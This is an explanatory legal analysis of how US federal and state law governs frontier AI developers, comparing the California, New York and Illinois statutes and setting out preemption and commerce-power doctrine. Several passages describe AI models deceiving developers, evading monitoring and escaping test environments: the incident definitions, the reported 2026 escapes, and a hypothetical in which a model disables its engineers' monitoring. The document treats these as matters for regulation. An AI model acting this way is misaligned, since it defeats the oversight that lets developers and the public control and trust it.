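# Federal and State Authority over Frontier AI Models in the United States

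## What federal and state powers are at issue?

Both the federal government and the states can regulate companies that build artificial intelligence (AI). California, New York and Illinois have enacted statutes addressing the risk that one of the most capable AI models contributes to mass death or very large damage. Congress has not enacted a similar law, though President Donald Trump and some of its members want one national standard to replace differing state laws. Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the Illinois statute in the state Senate, said, "We are not willing to wait for Congress to act" (Capitol News Illinois, 2026).

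### What the state statutes cover

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. Legislators need a definition that a company can check before it starts training, so they have based it on the amount of computation used in training. California set the pattern with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law defines a "foundation model" as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A foundation model counts as a frontier model if its training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. New York and Illinois use the same threshold. All three states impose their heaviest duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

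The threshold is an imperfect proxy for capability. The law firm Crowell & Moring reports in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) that only a handful of models exceed it today, but that analysts project about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. A fixed threshold will therefore eventually cover many models that are no longer at the frontier. It can also exclude dangerous models, because smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risk in the future, as California's legislature found. The legislature told the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year. There is no federal threshold yet, and Crowell & Moring notes that a presidential order on voluntary oversight of frontier models left the choice to the director of the National Security Agency.

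"Catastrophic risk" has a narrower meaning in these statutes than in ordinary speech. The three definitions are virtually identical, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine observed in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model in one of these ways:

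- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

A model that gave slightly bad medical advice to millions of people could cause more harm than the threshold requires and still fall outside the definition, because the harm would not come from a single incident or by a listed route. The legislatures also excluded lawful federal activity and information that is already public in much the same form.

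Most state AI laws deal with subjects other than frontier models. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) cites a count by New York University's Center on Tech Policy of 107 laws directly about AI, passed by 41 states in 2024. Twenty-two states barred the use of AI to make child sexual abuse material or other nonconsensual sexual imagery. Seventeen restricted the use of AI in political advertising or required campaigns to disclose it. Many of the remaining laws set up study bodies or research programs and regulated very little.

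A law on AI in hiring, schools or policing regulates how AI is used. It binds the employer, school district or police department, and it applies where the affected people are. A frontier statute binds the company that built the model, often before anyone outside the company has used it, and the same model then goes to customers in every state. A law on uses can also bind developers. Colorado's AI Act of 2024, in its original form, put documentation duties on developers as well as on the businesses using their systems, but only for systems that help decide matters such as jobs, housing, health care and education, and it was aimed at discrimination. The distinction matters because a federal ban on "state AI laws" would override both kinds, while a ban on state rules for model development would leave most of the 107 laws unaffected.

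### Listed powers and the police power

Congress has only the powers that the Constitution lists. Those most relevant to AI are the power to regulate interstate and foreign commerce and the powers over war and defense. Each state has a general authority, called the police power, to protect the health, safety and welfare of its residents. In *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012), the Supreme Court described this power as "possessed by the States but not by the Federal Government", a passage that the Congressional Research Service quotes in its primer *Federal Preemption* (2023). The case concerned a federal requirement to buy health insurance. A majority of the justices thought that the commerce power did not authorize the requirement, and the Court upheld it only as a tax. Massachusetts had been able to impose a similar requirement in 2006 under its police power.

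Federal and state powers overlap on frontier models. *AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025) suggests as a rule of thumb that a state's claim is strongest on local matters of health and safety, and the federal claim is strongest on interstate commerce and national security. Catastrophic risk clearly falls under both. A biological attack would kill the residents of particular places, and preventing such deaths is close to the core of the states' police power. The model that helped the attacker would also be a single product sold nationally and of obvious interest to the armed forces. Such overlap is ordinary in American law, and both governments may regulate the same company until something displaces one set of rules.

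### How federal law displaces state law

The usual limit on state power is the Supremacy Clause, which makes the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges to follow them over their own state's law. Lawyers call this displacement of state law preemption, and courts recognize three kinds.

Express preemption depends on the wording of a federal statute. If Congress barred states from requiring frontier developers to publish safety plans, the publication duties in all three state statutes would be preempted. Congress often adds a savings clause, which lists the state laws that stay in force, and litigation then centers on the meaning of short phrases. The Congressional Research Service reviews how courts have interpreted "related to", "covering" and "in addition to, or different than".

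Courts can infer field preemption without an express statement from Congress when federal regulation is so pervasive that it leaves no room for the states, or when the federal interest is dominant. If Congress required a federal license for every training run above 10^26 operations, with on-site inspectors and detailed rules for each stage, a court might well hold that states could not add their own licenses. The Supreme Court has found field preemption in alien registration, nuclear safety and locomotive equipment. A preempted field can be narrow, however. Bullock points out that courts read the Atomic Energy Act to displace state laws on building and operating nuclear plants and state laws motivated by radiological concerns, but many other state laws regulating those plants survived.

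Conflict preemption displaces individual state rules that conflict with federal law. In its simpler form, a company cannot obey both governments. If a federal regulation required developers to keep the results of biological-weapons tests secret and a state required them to publish the same results, the state rule would give way. In the other form, called obstacle preemption, a company could obey both, but the state law would frustrate Congress's purpose. For example, Congress might promise developers a decision on release within 30 days so that defensive cyber tools would reach users quickly, and a state might then impose a one-year wait. Judges who apply obstacle preemption have to decide what Congress intended, and some distrust that exercise. In 2009, Justice Clarence Thomas rejected the Supreme Court's approach to obstacle preemption as "inconsistent with the Constitution".

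These categories of preemption can apply together. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Court held that federal car-safety rules preempted injury claims that the statute's preemption clause did not cover. A state AI law not covered by a future federal preemption clause could still be preempted if it conflicted with federal law.

### The presumption against preemption

When the intent of Congress is unclear, a court may start by presuming that federal law does not supersede the states' historic police powers unless that was the "clear and manifest purpose of Congress". The classic statement of this presumption is in *Rice v. Santa Fe Elevator Corp.* (1947).

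The presumption against preemption protects the states less reliably than that wording suggests. The Congressional Research Service lists several decisions between 2000 and 2013 in which the Supreme Court found preemption without relying on the presumption. In *Puerto Rico v. Franklin California Tax-Free Trust* (2016), the Court suggested that the presumption does not apply when a statute contains an express preemption clause. Several federal appeals courts have followed that suggestion, while one has kept the presumption for areas that states have historically regulated. In *United States v. Locke* (2000), the Court also declined to apply the presumption to maritime commerce, a subject with a "history of significant federal presence".

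Much would depend on how a court described what a state law on frontier models regulates. California's lawyers would call SB 53 a public-safety law, while a developer's lawyers would say it regulates a national software market with military importance. The technology is too new for the federal or state government to have much history of regulating it.

### Floors and ceilings

Congress also decides whether states may set stricter rules than its own. A federal floor sets a minimum and lets states be stricter, whereas a federal ceiling forbids them to go further. For example, New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and California gives them 15 days. If Congress adopted a 15-day deadline, New York could keep its shorter one under a floor but not under a ceiling.

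A single federal statute can set a floor for some state rules and a ceiling for others. Under the federal pesticide law, states may generally regulate pesticides more strictly than the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) does, but they may not impose different labeling requirements, according to The Regulatory Review's *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (2026). On June 25, 2026, the Supreme Court held 7–2 in *Monsanto v. Durnell* that the law's express preemption clause bars suits over a missing cancer warning when the EPA has approved the label without one, according to Hjelmaas's *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings* (2026). A federal ceiling can thus block lawsuits by injured people as well as state legislation.

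A moratorium is a federal ban on making or enforcing a class of state laws for a fixed period. The version Congress considered for AI in 2025 would have blocked state laws without setting federal rules to replace them.

### Could, does and should

Arguments over AI federalism often conflate three questions: whether Congress could displace the state frontier statutes, whether existing law already does, and whether Congress should. Congress can displace them only within the limits of its enumerated powers. Courts decide whether existing law already displaces them, based on the Constitution and the statutes now in force. Whether Congress should displace them is a policy question, and a person can favor doing so while believing that the state statutes are valid today.

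*Hencely v. Fluor Corp.* (2026) distinguished the federal government's power to override state law from its actual use of that power. Winston Hencely, a former Army specialist, was severely injured in a 2016 suicide bombing at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. He sued the military contractor Fluor under South Carolina law for failing to supervise the bomber, who worked on the base. A federal appeals court held that federal law barred such suits when they arose from combat activities under military command. The Supreme Court disagreed, six to three. Justice Thomas, writing for the majority, accepted that Congress and the president have broad war powers but held that those powers do not by themselves bar every state claim connected with a war. Preemption has to come from the Constitution or a valid federal statute, and no statute barred this suit.

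Legal Planet's *An Encouraging Signal About Federal Preemption* (2026) reads the decision as a sign that the Court will not find preemption without a clear statutory basis. *Durnell*, decided two months later, is consistent with that reading because the Court enforced a preemption clause that Congress had written. Four justices (Thomas, Sotomayor, Kagan and Barrett) joined the majority in both cases. On that reading, the importance of frontier models to national security does not by itself preempt SB 53.

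Although there is no federal AI statute, other federal law can still limit state regulation of AI. The *Hencely* majority left in place a narrow doctrine that displaces state law that significantly conflicts with a "uniquely federal" interest. The dormant Commerce Clause, a rule courts infer from the Constitution, bars state laws that discriminate against or unduly burden interstate commerce, even where Congress has not acted.

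*Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton*, a Harvard Law Review essay on the president's December 2025 order, mainly criticizes the order for confusing what the law should be with what it is. It argues that the order treats state AI laws as constitutionally suspect because they differ from one another, although a federal preference for uniformity does not displace state law without authority from Congress. Other writers distinguish between favoring federal regulation and supporting broad preemption of state laws. Bullock thinks that in an ideal world the federal government would be the main regulator of frontier development, but he opposed the 2025 moratorium as premature and far too broad. Fu and Phillips-Robins also see model development as the strongest case for federal regulation, but judged in 2025 that preempting all state AI law was probably not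 yet necessary.

### The dispute from 2024 to 2026

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of SB 53, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The House of Representatives approved a ten-year moratorium on most state AI regulation in May 2025, but the Senate struck it on July 1 by a vote of 99 to 1 (Hung, *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, 2026). Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, and it took effect on January 1, 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court (The Next Web, 2026). Eight days later New York's governor signed the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, then signed a negotiated amendment in March 2026. Illinois followed with its *Artificial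 Intelligence Safety Measures Act* in July, and both statutes take effect on January 1, 2027. On March 20, 2026, the White House issued a framework that urged Congress to legislate but changed no law (Morgan Lewis, *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center*, 2026). The Great American AI Act, one of the 2026 bills, was introduced by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan and would displace state regulation of model development for three years (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). Any bill still unpassed will lapse in January 2027, when the Congress elected on November 3, 2026 takes office.

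## What do state frontier AI laws require?

California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risk, follow the plans they publish and report serious incidents. Developers do not need state approval before training or releasing a model, and officials cannot block a model under these laws because it is too dangerous. California's legislature tried to go further in 2024, but the bill failed, which explains much about the present laws.

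### SB 1047 and its successors

*Guide to SB 1047* by Zvi Mowshowitz explains that the bill, by state senator Scott Wiener, applied to models that took at least $100 million worth of computing power to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Before training a model, they would have needed a safety protocol and a way to shut the model down, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Before releasing it, they would have had to assess its risks and put reasonable safeguards in place, subject to outside audits. *SB 1047* also prohibited releasing a model that carried an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify their customers and be able to cut off a training run, and a new Board of Frontier Models would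 have overseen developers.

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. His main objection in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) was that the bill selected models by size and cost instead of by how people used them. He argued that a small specialized model might prove just as dangerous, while the bill would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large one. He wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted" for national-security risks, especially if Congress did not act, and he did not argue that the subject belonged to the federal government.

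SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly one year later, only partly addresses his objection. It still selects models by the computation used in training, but it requires much less of their developers, so covering a harmless model burdens its developer less. The legislature dropped the ban on unreasonably risky releases, the shutdown requirement, the duties on computing clusters, the new board and the audits. It kept the written safety plan, the whistleblower protections and the proposal for a public computing cluster. In his signing statement, which the Future of Privacy Forum quotes in *California's SB 53*, Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states and defended California's role in shaping AI policy "beyond our borders" while there was no comprehensive federal framework.

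Other states followed California. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but the governor's negotiated amendment repealed that text and replaced it with one close to California's, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The final version has no third-party audits or whistleblower protections, and its fines are lower than those first proposed, as MultiState reports in *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Illinois then included both audits and whistleblower protections in SB 315, and became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Before signing the bill on July 6, 2026, Governor JB Pritzker said that "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation", the Daily Herald reported.

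### The three statutes compared

The table follows the enacted texts: AGORA's copy of SB 53, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) for the final RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's text of SB 315.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
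| Revenue threshold for the heaviest duties | More than $500 million a year, including affiliates | Same | Same |
| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident of a listed kind | Same | Same |
| Published safety framework | Yes, reviewed yearly | Yes, reviewed yearly | Yes, from January 1, 2028, reviewed yearly |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent |
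| Recipient of ordinary incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the attorney general |
| Independent audits | None | None | Yearly, from January 1, 2028 |
| Whistleblower rules | Ban on retaliation; anonymous internal channel at large developers | None in the act | Ban on retaliation; anonymous internal channel at large developers |
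| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |
| Enforcer of those penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Effective date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |

The main duty in all three statutes is the safety framework, in which a large developer must explain how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does to reduce the risk, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects its systems from theft. The developer chooses the thresholds and the safeguards. It might write, for example, that it will withhold any model that substantially helps a novice to make a pathogen. Releasing such a model would then violate state law, because all three statutes penalize a large developer for breaking its own framework. The developer can weaken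 the commitment, but it must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. New York requires slightly more explanation because its developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject.

Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new model, giving basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and of outside evaluators' role. Developers can use the "system cards" they already publish with new models if the cards contain this information. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and avoid misleading statements, but the main penalty provisions apply only to large ones. In New York, companies that only use, host or build on another company's model are not frontier developers, as Davis Wright Tremaine explains in *NY Overhauls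 Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

The duty to report incidents is narrower than it may sound. A "critical safety incident" is one of four things:

- someone gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights (the numerical parameters set by training), and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
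- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Theft of the weights alone is not a reportable incident. A model's escape from a test environment and break-in to another company's computers would not normally be one either, if nobody was hurt and the model had not deceived its developer. Such escapes happened dozens of times in 2026, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Unless they involved deception of the fourth kind, California's law would have required developers to report few of them.

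Illinois's audits test whether a large developer has substantially complied with the statute's framework and transparency duties, and whether its internal controls work. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not tie the auditor's pay to the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. An audit can reveal that a developer ignored its own safety plan, but the auditor does not have to decide whether the plan was good enough.

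California and Illinois protect whistleblowers who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish these employees for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable superior about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. In California, these employees can sue, and a court can make the developer pay their legal fees if they win. If the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Illinois also amended its general Whistleblower Act to protect any employee who in good faith discloses a violation of SB 315.

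### What connects a developer to each state

SB 53 has no clause tying its duties to California. A company becomes a frontier developer by training a frontier model, and the definition does not mention where the company has offices, computers or customers. The omission made little practical difference to companies already based in the state, and Newsom wrote in his veto message that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were there. But as written, SB 53 also covers a developer in Boston with no California office. A court might read a territorial limit into the statute, and whether the Constitution would allow the law to reach that far is a separate question.

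New York's RAISE Act applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state". MultiState suggests that this narrower scope may help the law withstand legal challenges. But the limit excludes few commercial models, because to "deploy" a model means to make it available to someone else for use. A chatbot sold nationwide is therefore deployed partly in New York. The clause doesn't limit which activities the act covers, so once a model is available to New Yorkers, its developer must also explain how it secures and tests that model in other states.

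Illinois used almost the same words, but only for its disclosure statement, which large developers must file before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The act's provisions on frameworks, audits and incident reports have no such limit. A model that a company never offered in Illinois could fall outside the filing duty but, on a literal reading, still be subject to the rest of the act.

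New York, like Illinois, requires a disclosure statement. In both states the developer identifies its offices, major owners and contact people, and pays a share of the cost of administering the law. It must renew the statement every two years in New York and every year in Illinois. This requirement is the closest thing to a license in any of the statutes, because a company may not operate in the state without filing. But neither statute authorizes officials to refuse a complete filing because they consider the model unsafe. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid assessment. The daily penalty adds up to $365,000 over a year, which is less than 0.1 percent of revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million.

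### Training and internal use

Under all three laws, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run that it intends to take past the threshold. A large developer's framework must cover the security of unreleased model weights, the decision to use a model extensively inside the company, and the risk that such a model will evade oversight there.

Large developers must also send summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state, by default every three months. California lets the developer choose another reasonable schedule, while agencies in New York and Illinois have a role in setting one. The summaries are exempt from public-records laws, and officials must limit who sees them.

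These duties matter to the dispute over authority because they cover work inside a laboratory, possibly in another state, as well as products sold to residents. A state has an obvious interest in what its residents can buy, but its interest in an unreleased model held elsewhere depends on the possibility that the model, or someone who steals it, will eventually cause harm across state lines.

The statutes still leave developers in control of training. They do not prescribe tests, limit computation or specify when training must stop. If an internal assessment showed a serious danger, the developer would have to summarize the assessment for the state and follow its own framework. The state could penalize a false summary or a failure to follow the framework, but it could not use these laws to halt training that the framework allowed.

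### Redactions for national security

Publishing test results could show an attacker which model to steal or which safeguard to defeat. All three states therefore let developers redact published documents where necessary to protect national security, public safety, cybersecurity or trade secrets, or to comply with federal or state law. The developer initially decides what to redact, but must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of material it removed and why. It must also keep the unredacted version for five years.

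Suppose a developer found that its model could help design a biological weapon. The developer could publicly report that it had found a serious biological risk and added safeguards, while withholding the experimental details. If the attorney general thought it had withheld too much, the state could sue for failure to publish a compliant document. A state court might then have to decide whether a redaction was necessary for national security. The statutes do not specify whether the court should defer to a federal agency's opinion.

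The power to redact applies to documents that the developer publishes. Incident reports and summaries of internal-use assessments go to state officials confidentially, and the statutes protect them mainly by restricting access and disclosure. Officials may share incident reports with the federal government. California and Illinois require officials to "strongly consider" national security when sharing these reports, whereas New York lets its office decide whether to do so.

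In Illinois, a developer must give its auditor the unredacted versions of its published documents, but may forbid copying or require the auditor to read them on its premises. State officials can ask for the audit report, which may be redacted on the same grounds as the published documents. A private auditor may therefore learn more about a frontier model than the state agency that administers the law.

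### Federal standards and federal preemption

Under each statute, compliance with a federal standard can replace a state duty. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that addresses catastrophic risk and has incident-reporting rules substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. If a developer declares that it will follow the designated standard, California treats the developer as complying with the state's incident-reporting section. The developer must still publish a framework and a transparency report.

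New York's clause is similar, but the developer must send the state a copy of each report when it sends the original to federal authorities. The state therefore gets the information without using its own reporting form.

A developer can satisfy all of Illinois's SB 315, including the framework and audit duties, by meeting a designated federal standard. This is broader relief than California and New York offer, but the test for designation is stricter. The federal standard must match the state's incident-reporting rules, address catastrophic risk in substantially equivalent ways and require comparable independent audits. Illinois's agency must designate standards that qualify, while the agencies in California and New York may choose whether to do so.

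Suppose the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests advanced models for security risks, issued voluntary guidance asking developers to report incidents within 48 hours. California and New York could both designate the guidance if it covered equivalent incidents and information. Illinois could do so only if the guidance also required audits. A developer that opted in and then missed the deadline would violate state law, so the states would in effect be enforcing a federal standard, even though the federal government had no power to punish the developer.

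None of these clauses requires a state to accept a weaker federal rule. If Congress adopted a 30-day reporting deadline, state agencies would have no reason to treat it as equivalent to the state deadlines of 15 days or 72 hours. A developer that wanted to follow only the federal deadline would have to show that Congress had preempted the state one.

SB 53 states that it does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it. The New York and Illinois laws have no such provision, but the Supremacy Clause has the same effect without one.

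California made a more substantial concession on federal contracts. SB 53 does not apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If the Defense Department bought a version of a model under a contract that barred the developer from disclosing certain test results, SB 53 would not require the developer to publish those results. New York and Illinois have no equivalent clause, so the developer would have to rely on redaction in those states or argue that federal law protected the contract.

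California's Department of Technology reviews SB 53's definitions each year, and it must consider federal definitions and align its recommendations with those that suit the law's purposes. New York gave its new office broad power to make rules, including additional reporting and publication requirements, so New York's law could diverge from California's without another vote by the legislature.

California and Illinois limit local regulation of frontier AI, much as some members of Congress want to limit state regulation. California's SB 53 preempts local rules adopted since January 1, 2025 on frontier developers' management of catastrophic risk, and Illinois reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state.

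### An example developer

A hypothetical developer has its headquarters in California and its training computers in Texas. It serves customers in all fifty states, has annual revenue above $500 million and has released a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It has no offices or computers in New York or Illinois.

Under SB 53, California can already require a developer to publish a framework, issue a transparency report for each new model, submit regular summaries of its internal-use assessments and report incidents within 15 days. The state can also enforce the law's whistleblower rules. Under the law's text, these requirements apply wherever the computers are located. For example, the framework must explain how the developer protects weights stored in Texas, and the developer must report an incident at a Texas data center to California's Office of Emergency Services.

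New York's law will apply to the developer from January 1, 2027, because the released model is available to customers there. The developer must file a disclosure statement, contribute to the office's costs and meet the publication and reporting duties. Those duties cover the model's internal use in California and Texas as well as its use by New Yorkers. The developer might avoid the law by withdrawing the model from New York, if no development or operation took place there.

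Illinois's law takes effect on the same day and will require a filing, transparency reports, incident reports and whistleblower protections. Its framework and audit requirements take effect in 2028. The developer will already have a framework because California requires one, and it may be able to publish one document that meets all three states' requirements. It must also hire an auditor to comply with Illinois's law, and officials and customers everywhere will be able to read the published audit findings.

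Suppose that in March 2027 the released model, while working on the developer's own research in Texas, deceives engineers and disables part of their monitoring. Nobody is hurt, but the episode shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer must inform New York's office and both Illinois recipients within 72 hours of having facts that support a reasonable belief that the incident occurred. It must report to California within 15 days of discovering the incident. If people were in imminent danger, it would have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which could be a federal agency or the police in Texas. If it concealed the incident from all three states, each could seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation.

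The answer changes if the misbehaving model is new and unreleased. New York's act does not apply to that model if no one develops, deploys or operates any part of it in New York, though a remote employee who worked on it from Manhattan might bring it under the act. California's duties still apply. Illinois's also apply on a literal reading, because its incident-reporting section has no territorial limit. The developer could reasonably argue, however, that legislators did not mean to regulate a project carried out only in California and Texas.

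Texas hosts the training run but has no frontier AI statute, so it cannot demand any of these documents. The other 46 states where the developer has customers also have no such statute and cannot demand them either. Residents of these states can read what the developer publishes under the California, New York and Illinois laws, but their governments have no right under those laws to receive the confidential reports.

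### Legislation since SB 315

As of late October, *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, listed only California, New York and Illinois as having enacted frontier AI laws. Other legislatures, including Tennessee's, have considered bills. The report favors starting with mandatory transparency, on the grounds that the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules.

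California is now moving beyond transparency toward outside assessment. In 2026, Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organizations that assess the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. On September 18, after a series of incidents involving rogue AI systems, he ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described the order as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed.

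The resulting recommendations, published on November 18, would restore much of what the legislature dropped from SB 1047. The state would set baseline safety standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Developers would have to report a wider range of incidents. Officials could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. These proposals are not yet binding. In December, lawmakers opened the new session with bills on recursive self-improvement and on independent oversight of frontier developers, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

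California can currently fine the example developer for failing to report a dangerous model in Texas. Under the November recommendations, California might be able to order the developer to turn that model off for customers in all fifty states.

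## Can Congress regulate frontier AI and override the states?

Congress could override a California shutdown order and the three frontier statutes by passing a law that rests on one of its enumerated powers and regulates developers directly. The commerce power would support almost any frontier AI law Congress is likely to consider. Drafting the law is harder, because a clause that merely orders states not to legislate may be invalid. The First Amendment also limits both the federal and state governments when they require developers to publish information.

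### The commerce power

For almost sixty years after 1937, the Supreme Court read the commerce power so broadly that it seemed to have no limit, until *United States v. Lopez* set one. Federal prosecutors had charged a twelfth-grade student under the Gun-Free School Zones Act for carrying a handgun into a San Antonio school. The U.S. Supreme Court (1995) struck down the act because it neither regulated a commercial activity nor required any link between the gun and interstate commerce.

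In *Lopez*, the Supreme Court sorted the commerce power into three categories, which Justia's *The Commerce Clause as a Source of National Police Power* sets out. Congress may regulate the channels of interstate commerce, such as highways; the instrumentalities of that commerce and the people and things moving in it; and activities that substantially affect it. The government relied on the last category, arguing that guns near schools lead to crime, that crime raises insurance costs and disrupts teaching, and that badly taught pupils become less productive workers. In a passage that Open Casebook reprints, Chief Justice William Rehnquist objected that accepting this argument would require the Court to "pile inference upon inference" and would give Congress a general police power.

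Ten years later, *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005) showed how much power Congress still had. California allowed patients to grow cannabis for medical use, but federal agents destroyed six plants that Diane Monson had grown at home for that purpose. Although Monson neither bought nor sold cannabis, the Court upheld the federal ban, six to three, because Congress could rationally conclude that home-grown cannabis in total would affect the national market. The Court relied on *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), in which an Ohio farmer had exceeded a federal quota by growing wheat for his own farm. Although his crop alone did not affect the price of wheat, the combined crops of many such farmers would.

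In *Sebelius*, the health-insurance case, five justices reasoned that Congress cannot use its commerce power to push people into a market, because the power to regulate commerce presupposes some commerce to regulate. That objection would apply to a law ordering a software company to start training models, but not to duties that begin when a company starts a training run. Congress could also tax large training runs, since the Court upheld the insurance requirement as a tax.

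Most frontier regulation is easy to justify under these cases, since developers sell access to their models nationwide. It is hardest to justify for a model that never leaves the company. Suppose a firm in Texas trains a model on its own computers using more than 10^26 operations, never releases it, and uses it only in its Texas offices to write software. Congress wants to require the firm to test whether the model can help make biological weapons.

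The firm could invoke *Lopez* because it sells no access to the model, and helping someone commit mass murder is a crime rather than a commercial transaction. *United States v. Morrison* (2000) would also help the firm, because the Court rejected a federal remedy for violence against women despite extensive congressional findings about its economic cost. If Congress justified the testing duty only by the economic cost of a possible massacre, it would be relying on the same kind of inference from violent crime to interstate commerce.

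The government would have the better argument under *Raich*. Training a model is production, and the firm does it for commercial advantage. A model that writes software in-house replaces software or AI services that the firm would otherwise buy, much as the farmer's wheat replaced wheat from the market. Congress could also reasonably fear that exempting internal models would encourage developers to keep their most dangerous work internal, which would undermine the rules for models on sale. A court would therefore very likely uphold the duty. Congress could strengthen its case by limiting the law to models trained with chips or data that had crossed state lines, a kind of link that the statute in *Lopez* did not require.

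### War, defense and necessary means

The Constitution also empowers Congress to declare war, raise and support armies and maintain a navy. These powers reach well into civilian life. In *Woods v. Cloyd W. Miller Co.* (1948), the Court upheld federal rent control after the fighting in the Second World War had ended, because the war had caused the housing shortage. The justices recognized the danger in that reasoning, since modern war affects the whole economy for years and a war power that lasted as long as those effects could swallow up Congress's other powers and those of the states.

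For frontier AI, the defense powers would matter most where the commerce argument is weakest. Congress could cite them to require developers to protect model weights from foreign theft, even developers with no customers. It could also use them to justify compelling conduct that *Sebelius* would not let it compel under the commerce power alone. Congress can draft soldiers and make manufacturers fill military orders first, so it could probably make a developer give the armed forces priority access to a model.

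The Necessary and Proper Clause lets Congress choose suitable means for exercising its other powers. Since *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), courts have asked whether the means are plainly adapted to a legitimate end, not whether they are indispensable. Congress could therefore require record-keeping, inspections and whistleblower protection to help enforce a safety rule. In *Raich*, Justice Antonin Scalia relied on the clause to explain why Congress may regulate a local activity that would otherwise undercut a national scheme. But the clause does not create a separate power over public safety, and in *Sebelius* it did not justify the insurance requirement.

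### Commands to state governments

Even when Congress has power over a subject, it may not order states to pass, refrain from passing or administer laws. The Supreme Court developed this anti-commandeering rule in three cases.

The first, *New York v. United States* (1992), concerned low-level radioactive waste. Congress had told states to arrange for its disposal by a deadline or take ownership of the waste and liability for it. The Court struck down that provision because Congress could not have ordered a state to do either. Congress could regulate the companies that produced the waste, but it could not make a state legislature do so on its behalf.

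*Printz v. United States* (1997) extended the rule to state and local officials. Two sheriffs challenged a federal gun law that temporarily required local police chiefs to check the backgrounds of people buying handguns. The Court held that Congress could not force local officers to carry out a federal program. For the same reason, Congress could not order California's Office of Emergency Services to collect federal incident reports. It would have to use a federal agency or persuade the state to volunteer.

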